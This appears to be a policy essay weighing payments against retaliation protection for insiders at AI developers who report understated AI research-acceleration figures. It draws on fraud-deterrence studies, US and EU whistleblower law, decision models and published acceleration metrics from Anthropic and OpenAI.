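Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state law to identify a comparison group. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false claims acts that could cover financial fraud. If a company with misleading accounts had sold shares to a state's pension fund, an insider might claim a reward for exposing it. Companies in those funds' portfolios therefore already faced paid whistleblowers, so the SEC programme changed less for them than for other companies.

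The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. Berger and Lee also found an 11.5% fall when companies first became exposed to the state laws, with a larger effect where whistleblowers stood to gain more. This difference is some of the best evidence that the money itself matters, because a general fear of exposure would not explain it. Lee's dissertation had earlier estimated the effect of the state laws at 7%, so the size depends on how one measures it.

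These percentages are based on a score that predicts misstatements from a company's accounts, not on a count of actual frauds. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, the score's inputs include the quality of the company's accruals, its business performance and its outside financing. Accruals are revenues and costs that a company records before or after the cash moves, and they give managers some room to make results look better. A lower score could mean that accounts were more honest, or that some managers had learned to hide fraud in places the score does not cover.

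Zhu and Wiedman (2017), in *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?*, asked almost the same question. They modelled accruals using a company's cash flows, revenue and physical assets, and treated unusually large accruals as possible signs of aggressive accounting. Their answer was yes, according to the title of a later summary, *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). The agreement with Berger and Lee is reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent because both inferred behaviour from published accounts around the same change in the law.

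### The British regulators' objections

In July 2014, two regulators of British banks, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. After looking at the American programmes, they reported finding no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of tips. They argued that rewards would benefit only the few people whose information led to large fines, would be costly to administer, and might encourage malicious reports. They also feared that employees would bypass their companies' own reporting systems.

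The regulators' claim about the evidence is now out of date, because most of the research described above came later. Their point that few people benefit remains more convincing, since the SEC and the IRS turn down so many claims.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Inside Track* (2024), which recommended rewards for whistleblowers who expose economic crime. The paper drew heavily on the record of North American programmes. Money recovered after a tip is weaker evidence than a comparison like Berger and Lee's, because the authorities might have recovered some of it anyway. The British government has since moved towards the institute's position by introducing percentage rewards for tax informants.

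American business groups share the fear that employees will bypass internal channels. The Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, suggested in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) that a relator's award be capped at 10% if the relator sued without first using the company's reporting system. Dey and colleagues tested whether higher rewards made employees less likely to report internally before suing, and found no such effect. About 30% of suits by employees who had gone straight to the authorities settled, compared with about 25% of suits by those who had first complained internally.

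These figures leave out problems that companies fixed after an internal complaint, because no lawsuit followed. They are still evidence against the idea that an employee who goes directly to the government probably has a weak case. The proposed cap would also push the engineer with the 2.5x estimate to warn managers first.

### Money and moral motives

A reward might also weaken the reasons people already have for reporting. An engineer who would have exposed the 1.4x filing out of duty might hesitate if colleagues could say the engineer did it for the money.

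Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed more than 2,000 employees for *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). Participants read about misconduct at a company and predicted what they would do under different laws, which offered a reward, protected them from retaliation, imposed a duty to report or punished silence. Money made the most difference when the misconduct did not strike people as very wrong. When it did, a reward was often unnecessary and could even reduce reporting. Participants also thought money would influence other people more than themselves.

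People are poor judges of how they would behave with a career at stake, so the survey can't settle the matter. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment in which participants made choices for real money. They reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020) that rewards increased whistleblowing without substantially displacing other motives. The stakes were tiny compared with a job, but the experiment measured what people did instead of what they predicted they would do.

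Whistleblowers usually describe their motives as moral. In interviews for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, relators in cases against drug companies most often cited integrity, justice and altruism. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found a moral motive in at least 87% of well-known cases and a financial one in 27%. But people have an incentive to describe themselves this way. Bankhead (2010) notes that Kesselheim's team acknowledged both this bias and that they had studied only successful cases.

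Employees can also have a moral motive to report and still stay silent. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) that employees filed more workplace safety complaints after increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Their moral motives presumably hadn't changed, so some of them must have been staying silent because they couldn't afford to risk their jobs.

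The evidence gives little reason to think that a large award would reduce the total number of tips. In the courts that Dey and colleagues studied, suits did not fall when rewards rose, as they would have if rewards had driven away more relators than they attracted. A small award, such as the $100,000 possible under California's current cap, is riskier because it might not persuade a highly paid researcher to report, but would still let the company portray a researcher who did report as greedy.

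The influence of a reward would also depend on how the engineer sees the offence. One who fears recursive self-improvement may think the false figure endangers everyone and need no payment to report it. A colleague who saw the same estimate might consider the false figure a paperwork violation, and would then fit Feldman and Lobel's description of the people whom money influences most.

### False accusations and profitable delays

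Dyck and colleagues checked whether baseless claims were more common in health care, where the rewards are largest. A smaller share of suits there ended in dismissal or a settlement under $3 million than in other industries. But these were shareholder suits, and many baseless accusations by employees would never lead to one. Dey and colleagues' data provide a better test because relators filed the suits. Fewer than 30% ended in a settlement. Many of the other claims may have been true but hard to prove, so the failure rate doesn't measure how many relators lied or misunderstood what they saw.

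Casey and Niblett show in a theoretical model that the cost of bringing a qui tam suit, which the relator loses if the case fails, discourages people with poor information more than people with good information. They conclude that higher costs and lower rewards can sometimes produce better enforcement. Submitting a tip to an agency costs almost nothing, so an agency that pays awards has to screen out more weak claims itself.

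That sorting would be especially hard for tips about acceleration figures. An employee might sincerely believe a colleague's estimate of a 2.5x speedup that the company had rejected for counting only the tasks AI does best.

Awards can also tempt people to delay reporting. Scheetz and Wall ran an experiment with office workers and managers, using frauds above and below the threshold for an SEC award. Awareness of the law appeared to increase participants' intention to delay reporting. In follow-up interviews, people seemed confused about whether the threshold applied to the fraud or to the penalty, even after reading the rule.

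Penalties that accumulate daily would make waiting more tempting. Under the July federal bill's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, a 10% award would grow by $100,000 each day the false figure stood. The engineer would risk losing the award to a colleague who reported first, and an agency could reduce awards for unreasonable delay, as the SEC does. But because only a handful of people would know about the estimate, the engineer might feel safe waiting another month for an additional $3 million.

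### What carries over to AI developers

The best reason to expect paid tips to help with AI reports is that insiders have information almost nobody else has. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees learn about fraud as a by-product of their ordinary work, while outsiders must search for it. Employees have at least as much of an advantage when the information is an AI developer's internal estimates. Journalists and financial analysts exposed many of the corporate frauds in the study's sample, but they had prices, accounts and customers to examine, and a developer's confidential filing would give them much less.

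The evidence on deterrence is harder to apply to AI developers. Medicare records every payment, so Leder-Luis could measure the fall in suspicious ones. Accounting researchers can build a fraud score because companies have published comparable accounts for decades and investigators have proved many of them false. A rule on acceleration figures would begin with a few developers, no record of proven understatements and no settled method of calculation. If the average reported figure rose after the government introduced awards, companies might have become more honest, or their research might just have sped up.

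Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. The False Claims Act provides for triple damages, and a successful SEC case can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. If awards raised the chance of exposing an understatement from 10% to 20%, the company's expected fine would rise by at most $100,000 under California's $1 million cap. A large developer would accept that increase to avoid delaying its next model.

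Many health care frauds also needed a large workforce. The settlement over unnecessary admissions at Community Health Systems covered 119 hospitals, where many doctors, nurses and billing staff could have noticed something. At an AI company, perhaps ten people would know that the company had estimated 2.5x and reported 1.4x. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18% for ten people and 87% for a hundred. If an award raised each person's chance to 3%, these chances would rise to 26% and 95%. The award would add about eight percentage points in either case, but if only ten people knew, most understatements would still go unreported.

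Slow enforcement would also be a problem. In Dey and colleagues' data, Justice Department investigations lasted 409 days on average. In that time, a developer would file four more quarterly reports and might train several new models.

Finally, awards large enough to persuade a hospital employee may not be enough for an AI researcher. Dey and colleagues estimate that a relator could expect about $140,000 from a suit, after allowing for the high chance of getting nothing. They also estimate that whistleblowers' yearly income was up to 8.6%, or about $6,500, lower afterwards, though the income figures are rough because they inferred them from the neighbourhoods where people lived. For most employees, the expected reward was worth nearly three years' pay and easily covered the loss, but they doubt that it would be enough for senior managers. A researcher earning $1 million a year who lost the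 same 8.6% would lose $86,000 a year, which would exceed the $140,000 reward in less than two years.

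## Protection from retaliation compared with payment

A well-paid researcher can lose more by reporting than any likely award would bring. A law can also reduce that loss, by stopping the employer from punishing the researcher or by making it pay for the damage. American lawmakers who have addressed AI whistleblowers have mostly chosen this approach. Neither California's AI act nor the main bills in Congress offer an award.

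### What protects an AI employee today

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that Congress has protected whistleblowers in private companies through separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, rather than through a single federal law. Congress has written no such law for AI, so most insiders depend on the law of the state where they work, which for many is California.

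California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would give the engineer in the invented example the best protection. It prohibits employers from punishing employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or a superior. The engineer would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. The statute applies even if reporting problems is part of the engineer's job. If the company fired the engineer within 90 days of the report, a court would presume retaliation until the company gave a legitimate reason.

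The statute protects employees but generally not independent contractors, and it covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. If a rule required developers to report the acceleration figure, telling the agency about the 2.5x estimate would qualify. Without such a rule, the engineer would have to argue that reporting the 1.4x figure broke some other law, such as SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

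SB 53's own whistleblower clauses cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold for such a danger as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

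A researcher who measures how much AI speeds up coding probably doesn't belong to this narrow class, while a colleague on the safety team who reads the researcher's estimate might. Section 1102.5 covers both if they report lawbreaking, so the difference matters mainly when the researcher thinks the speedup is dangerous but can't name a law that the company has broken.

Outside evaluators have even less protection. An employee of a testing organisation who saw the 2.5x estimate would work for that organisation, not the developer. The developer could retaliate by ending the partnership or asking for a different evaluator, and neither California law was written to address that.

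A federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, so it now covers Anthropic's staff if the false figure also misled investors. The act's history shows the risk of narrow definitions. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010.

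An insider also needs permission to hand over the evidence, since an internal estimate of research speed could be a trade secret. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose such information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who warned about a speedup that no rule required the company to report might therefore not be immune.

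The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months (Ganz and Koch, 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*). The directive does not require governments to pay awards.

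The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from companies that build general-purpose models and fine them for misleading answers, although it does not require developers to publish an acceleration figure. If the Commission asked about research speed and the company answered 1.4x, the directive would protect an employee in Dublin who reported the 2.5x estimate. An engineer in San Francisco could report the same estimate, but European courts could do little about a dismissal in California, and section 1102.5 does not cover violations of European law.

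### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create the first federal protection specifically for AI insiders. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI, security flaws that might let outsiders steal a company's technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public.

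An employee would only have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights.

The bill has not become law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections.

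The act would cover the engineer if the company had sent the 1.4x figure to a federal agency. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, so the engineer could point to a violation of federal law even if the company had filed the figure voluntarily. The act would not cover a report that the company had broken only a California reporting rule. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to extend the act to violations of state AI laws, because states have moved faster than it has.

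The engineer could rely on the clause on dangers instead, but would have to show both a specific danger and an inadequate response from the company. Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. A warning that research at 2.5x might one day run out of control could easily be such a report.

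Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, included whistleblower protection in the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026. It would have protected employees and contractors who reported any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The remedies listed in the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office match those in Grassley's bill. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) presented the draft as raising leading state protections to a national standard. The draft was weaker than California's general statute in one respect, because it did not cover reports of state law violations.

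*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the two authors then divided the draft into smaller bills. Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act in July. They dropped the whistleblower section, which a post on the LessWrong forum, *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, calls the draft's best-thought-out provision. The post points out that the July bill lets any member of the public report incidents confidentially to the government, so an employee could use the channel but would have no protection afterwards.

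That criticism is too strong for employees in California. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law, and according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July bill preserves state laws that apply to all employers. The criticism fits better in a state like Texas, which has no general whistleblower statute for private employees.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan's November revision would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal bill. SB 53's whistleblower clauses would probably survive that revision. Neither that report nor the Politico account that Lau and colleagues summarise mentions any new federal protection for whistleblowers.

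Outside California, New York and Illinois have general laws that protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the employer has broken no law. But a Utah AI bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

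The table shows how each law or bill would apply to an employee who reports that the 1.4x figure is false, first under an imagined California reporting rule and then under an imagined federal one.

| Law or bill | Under a California rule | Under a federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 (in force) | Yes | Yes, if the employee works in California |
| SB 53 (in force) | Risk staff only, if the rule were part of the act | Risk staff only, and only for a catastrophic danger |
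| EU directive (in force) | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Only for a specific danger that the company mishandled | Yes |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (pending) | No | No |

### What an insider weighs

Protection and payment can be compared by putting both into one decision. Suppose an insider reports if

*p* × *a* × *S* / (1 + *r*)^*t* + *M* > (1 − *k*) × *L*

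- *p* is the insider's estimate of the chance that the tip leads to an award.
- *a* is the share of the sanction that the award programme pays.
- *S* is the monetary sanction that the government collects.
- *r* is the yearly rate at which the insider discounts future money, and *t* is the number of years until payment.
- *M* is the moral value of reporting, measured as the most money the insider would give up to do it.
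- *L* is the loss the insider would expect from reporting without any legal protection.
- *k* is the share of that loss that protection repairs.

An award programme raises the value of reporting to an insider, while a law against retaliation reduces the loss the insider is left with after reporting.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 suggests a realistic value for *L*. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he risked nearly $2 million of his vested equity by refusing to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. No award programme would have paid him for refusing, so his moral reasons had to outweigh the whole risk.

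Suppose *L* is $2 million and, for now, that protection repairs none of it. Suppose also that the chance of an award is one in five, the wait is five years and the discount rate is 5%. These figures are illustrative, although the Hyundai engineer did wait five years. The table uses an award share of 30%.

| | $1 million penalty | $1 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $300,000 | $300 million |
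| Value today if payment were certain | $235,000 | $235 million |
| Value today at a one-in-five chance | $47,000 | $47 million |
| Moral value needed to justify a $2 million loss | over $1.95 million | none |

With a $1 million penalty, the award makes almost no difference, since even an immediate and certain payment of $300,000 would cover only 15% of the loss. With a $1 billion penalty, the expected award is more than twenty times the loss, and the whistleblower would break even with a chance of payment just under 1%. Under the same assumptions, the expected award equals the loss when the penalty is about $43 million at a 30% share, or about $128 million at 10%.

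Protection is worth more than an award when penalties are low. A law that reliably compensated for half the loss would be worth $1 million to this insider, about twenty times the award from a $1 million penalty. It would still be worth $1 million if the penalty were $1 billion, because its value does not depend on what the government collects.

Expected values also overstate the appeal of large, uncertain awards to someone who could not afford to lose. Suppose the engineer has $3 million in total, including the $2 million at risk, and cares equally about each doubling or halving of wealth. If the award is $300 million, reporting gives an 80% chance of ending up with $1 million and a 20% chance of ending up with about $236 million in today's money. The bad outcome is about 1.6 halvings and the good one about 6.3 doublings. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss is 1.27 and the gain is 1.26,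 so the engineer would narrowly prefer to stay silent. If protection restored $1 million of the loss, reporting would clearly be better, so even a huge award works much better with protection than alone.

### What protection leaves unrepaired

The largest weakness of the usual remedies is that they may not cover lost equity. Ganz and Koch write that the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to employees' self-reported pay data. If a court counted only salary, double back pay would do little more than replace the engineer's ordinary total pay. Courts have sometimes included lost shares in compensation, but Gitau and colleagues consider the law on unvested equity unsettled. An engineer whose shares would have tripled in value during a long lawsuit could lose far more than a year's pay.

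An award could also make up for a fall in the share price after news of the false filing, but protection can't, because that loss doesn't involve retaliation.

An employee on a work visa who is fired may have only weeks to find a new sponsor or leave the country, while a lawsuit over the dismissal could take years. Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers with a credible case stay temporarily. They also want courts to be able to order a company to stop the retaliation before the case ends.

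Employees must also prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell from the timing alone who is right. A presumption like California's would at least require the company to explain the dismissal.

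Larger penalties for retaliation could prevent some of these losses. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Fines that large would give the company's lawyers a strong reason to leave the engineer alone, whereas back pay for one employee is a trivial cost to a large developer.

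The moral value of reporting also depends on whether anyone will act. An engineer who expects the agency to ignore the 2.5x estimate would see little good in sending it. Ganz and Koch call this expectation the main deterrent to whistleblowing. They recommend deadlines like the European ones and technical staff who can understand the tips. These changes would help both systems, since an agency that ignores tips will not pay awards either.

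### From one insider to fifty

The government needs only one good tip. If each of *n* insiders independently has a chance *q* of reporting, the chance of at least one tip is again 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Each insider's assumed chance of reporting | 10 insiders | 50 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10% | about 39% |
| 3% | about 26% | about 78% |

A company that cuts the number of people who know the estimate from fifty to ten could therefore lower the overall chance of a tip, even if the government triples each person's willingness to report. Ten insiders who each have a 3% chance of reporting are less likely to produce a tip than fifty who each have a 1% chance.

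The decision model gives a rough estimate of what would raise the reporting rate from 1% to 3%. If one insider in ten would give up $1 million to report and one in a hundred would give up $2 million, with the share falling at a constant percentage rate in between, then 1% report when the unrepaired loss is $2 million. For 3% to report, the net loss has to fall by about $480,000. Protection could achieve this by repairing about a quarter of the loss, and an award could achieve it if the penalty were about $10 million, with a 30% share and the earlier odds and delay. The award from a $1 million penalty would raise the reporting rate only to about 1.1%, and the chance of a tip from fifty insiders from 39% to 43%.

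These percentages hold only if insiders decide independently, and colleagues rarely do. They share a manager, a view of the company's mission and a financial interest in its shares. If they all trust the chief executive, or all saw a colleague lose a job after complaining, the fiftieth insider adds little to the chance that someone will report.

Suppose a company is equally likely to have a culture in which nobody would report or one in which each insider has a 6% chance of reporting. The average is still 3%, but the chance of a tip from fifty insiders falls from 78% to 48%. With ten insiders, it falls only from 26% to 23%. Shared fear therefore removes much of the apparent benefit of having many witnesses. Protection might help in a way that the formula leaves out, because seeing one whistleblower keep their job could change what all the others expect.

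Shared beliefs can also bring people forward together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, and some of them might not have spoken up alone. But each person who knows about a false figure may wait for somebody else to take the risk, and a reward for the first useful tip gives them a reason not to wait.

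### How high a reward can go

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), Yehonatan Givati, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examined the limits of raising awards to cover an insider's loss. In his model, employees suffer a personal loss when they report, and a higher reward persuades more of them to accept it. But it also makes false reports more tempting. The optimal reward balances these effects, so it can be lower than the amount that would bring in the most tips.

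Keeping the reward below the sanction also prevents collusion. If the government paid out more than it collected, a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the difference. Under the earlier assumptions, an award would have to be about $12.8 million to offset a $2 million loss. If the penalty were $1 million, the company could deliberately file a false figure, have an employee report it, pay the fine and share a profit of almost $12 million with the employee.

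A reward no larger than the penalty can't make up for a penalty that is too small. At the assumed odds and delay, even an award of 100% of a $1 million penalty would be worth only about $157,000 to the insider. A legislature would have to raise the penalty before relying on payment, or put more effort into protecting insiders from retaliation.

If the reward is smaller than the sanction, a company could in principle pay one insider more to stay quiet than the government would pay for the tip, and still spend less than the sanction. This becomes more expensive as more people know. If the award is 30% of the sanction, matching it for four insiders would cost the company more than the sanction.

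### The case for protection without payment

The decision model gives a good reason for relying on protection alone. If protection made up for everything a person lost by reporting, anyone who cared at all about exposing the false figure would report it, and payment would matter only to people who didn't care. Since many AI researchers worry about the technology they are building, a government might get most of the tips it needs just by protecting those who report.

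Protection can also work before anyone breaks a law, whereas an award programme needs a violation, a successful case and money to share. Bullock and Arnold value Grassley's bill mainly because it would protect warnings about serious dangers that no law yet prohibits. In AI, a year or more could pass between the first internal warning and the first enforceable rule. An engineer who reported dangerously fast research in that period could keep their job under a good protection law, but could not receive an award because there would be no fine to share.

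Laws against retaliation put little burden on honest companies, which only have to refrain from punishing people who report lawfully. Bullock and Arnold note that even some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation reacted favourably to the whistleblower protections in SB 53. A protected employee may also stay at the company and keep seeing its internal estimates, whereas one who has collected a large award will probably have left. Without a payment, a company's lawyers cannot argue that a witness invented the allegation for money.

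The evidence for protection alone is weaker than these arguments. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits, but that figure doesn't show how many whistleblowers would have stayed silent without legal protection. Bullock and Arnold cite the SEC's awards of more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, but the SEC both pays whistleblowers and protects them, so its record cannot show what protection alone would achieve.

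Protection is still the better first step where penalties are as low as California's, because an award could add little. Where penalties are tens of millions of dollars or more, payment can persuade people to report when protection can't, such as an engineer who would lose money on company shares or would never work at a leading developer again.

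## What an insider could prove about an understated figure

An engineer who decides to report the 1.4x filing still needs evidence investigators can use. If the company had inflated its revenue, investigators could check its books against accounting standards. An acceleration figure is harder to check because it compares the speed of the company's research with what that speed would have been without AI, which nobody has measured.

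No American law appears to prescribe how to estimate the figure. Developers have published a growing number of related figures, but these count different things.

### What the published figures count

| Figure | Value in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code written by Claude | over 80% in May, over 90% in September | Share of code, whatever it adds to the research |
| Anthropic: work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August | Share of research work that Claude mostly does itself |
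| Anthropic: growth in benchmark scores | 1.9x the earlier rate | Improvement in the models, from any cause |
| Anthropic: staff polls | around 12x in October | How productive individuals think they are |
| OpenAI: success on two- to four-hour tasks | 46% in October | Tasks that researchers chose to give to AI agents |
| OpenAI: working time of agents | 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October | Activity, useful or not |

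Anthropic gave the 80% figure in its June post *When AI Builds Itself* and the higher one in its prospectus. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from Anthropic's published code output how much faster its researchers were working. He acknowledged that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. An insider who thought the share should be 40% would be disputing thousands of small judgements.

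Benchmark scores come closest to providing a multiple. A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, and Anthropic combines the results of many into one index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Subtracting the other 20% of the acceleration would leave about 1.7x, so the same company could report 1.9x or 1.7x depending on whether the rule covered all progress or only AI's part in it.

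OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), contains figures that differ even more, as summarised in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents' working time rose elevenfold, and their success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March. But OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the research group Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 14 points in Epoch's own estimate. If 14 points is the old pace, its models are improving only about 1.2 times as fast, although the two estimates cover different periods and models.

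OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which would change the success rate even if the agents had not improved. The rate also varies by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which concern the software that runs finished models. OpenAI had said in September, in its earlier report *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such metrics.

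Anthropic's safety policy contains something closer to a legal definition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation could plausibly explain the difference.

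Anthropic's position on this threshold changed within a few months. In its August risk report, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In September, it still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It then estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the technical document for one new model, as Mowshowitz notes, and 1.7x in the document for another. On November 9, it said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

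An employee who saw drafts of those last two documents might have thought they exposed a lie. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) points out that both could be true, because one was about a single model and the other was about the direction of the company's research.

### Four ways for a figure to be too low

An acceleration figure of 1.4x could be too low because of a wrong input, a convenient definition, a missing estimate or an honest difference of opinion. No statute or study appears to classify false figures this way, and no court has ruled on one, so the judgements below about which records would support a case are predictions.

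A company could understate its figure by entering a wrong input. Suppose the rule tells developers to divide the quarter's gain in benchmark scores by the average quarterly gain before AI did much of the research, which was 4 points. The company's best internal model gained 10 points, which gives 2.5x. The company instead enters 5.6 points, the gain of a weaker model it has already released, and files 1.4x.

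The engineer might have the dashboard with the 10-point gain, the log of the test that produced it, and the worksheet behind the filing. Together, these records would make a strong case that the filed number is wrong, because the rule fixes the formula and only one input is in dispute. Companies do keep such records. For example, METR's access at Anthropic included scores for unreleased models, surveys of how much AI helped each team, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself.

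The same records might not show that anyone lied. METR (2026) found a mistake in Anthropic's February risk report, where the summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as negative. Anyone with the raw answers could confirm the error, but one miscounted answer is not evidence of intent. To prove that the company entered 5.6 deliberately, the engineer would need the worksheet's edit history or a message in which someone explained the change.

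Computing records are less useful. An engineer who allocates chips could show that research agents used three times as much computing power as the company had declared. That would matter under California's proposal to make developers disclose this amount, but it would not show that the research went faster.

An insider could prove a date more easily than a multiple. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check Anthropic's claim to have delayed a training run by at least six weeks, because the company's documents are the only source for the plan and the delay. An insider with two dated schedules could quickly confirm or refute such a claim.

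**A definition chosen to lower the result.** Now suppose the rule says only that developers must report how much AI speeds up their research. The company's research goes 2.5 times as fast as it did before AI helped much, up from 1.8 times as fast last year. If the company uses last year as its baseline, it can report 2.5/1.8, or about 1.4x, without changing any measurements.

The company could also reach 1.4x by attributing less of the gain to AI. At 2.5x, the gain is 1.5 times the old pace, and the company could credit AI with 27% of that and better ideas, data and staff with the rest. The figure also depends on which models are included. Infobae reports that METR got 1.9x instead of Anthropic's published 1.7x because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

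All of these choices can be reasonable. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speedup look too large. If the company describes its method in the filing, the 1.4x figure is true as described. The engineer can then object to the rule but has no case against the company.

The case becomes much stronger if the company hid its choice of method. The engineer would want the method used in earlier quarters, the same quarter's result under several methods, and any messages about the threshold. A message in which a manager asks which version stays below 2x could be the most valuable document in the investigation, because it would help show that the company picked the definition for its result and would undermine a good-faith defence like the one in SB 53.

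Mislabeled research poses a similar problem. Anthropic is trying a rule that makes it wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, but the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt. An employee who saw capability research labeled as safety work would have to prove what it was for, which is hard because much research serves both purposes.

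**An internal estimate left out.** In the original example, the company has an internal estimate of 2.5x but files 1.4x without mentioning the higher figure. Whether the filing is false depends on what the company had to report. If the rule asks for its best estimate, the dated record of the 2.5x estimate is important evidence that the filing was false. If the rule asks for any reasonable estimate, the company can say that it considered several and chose one.

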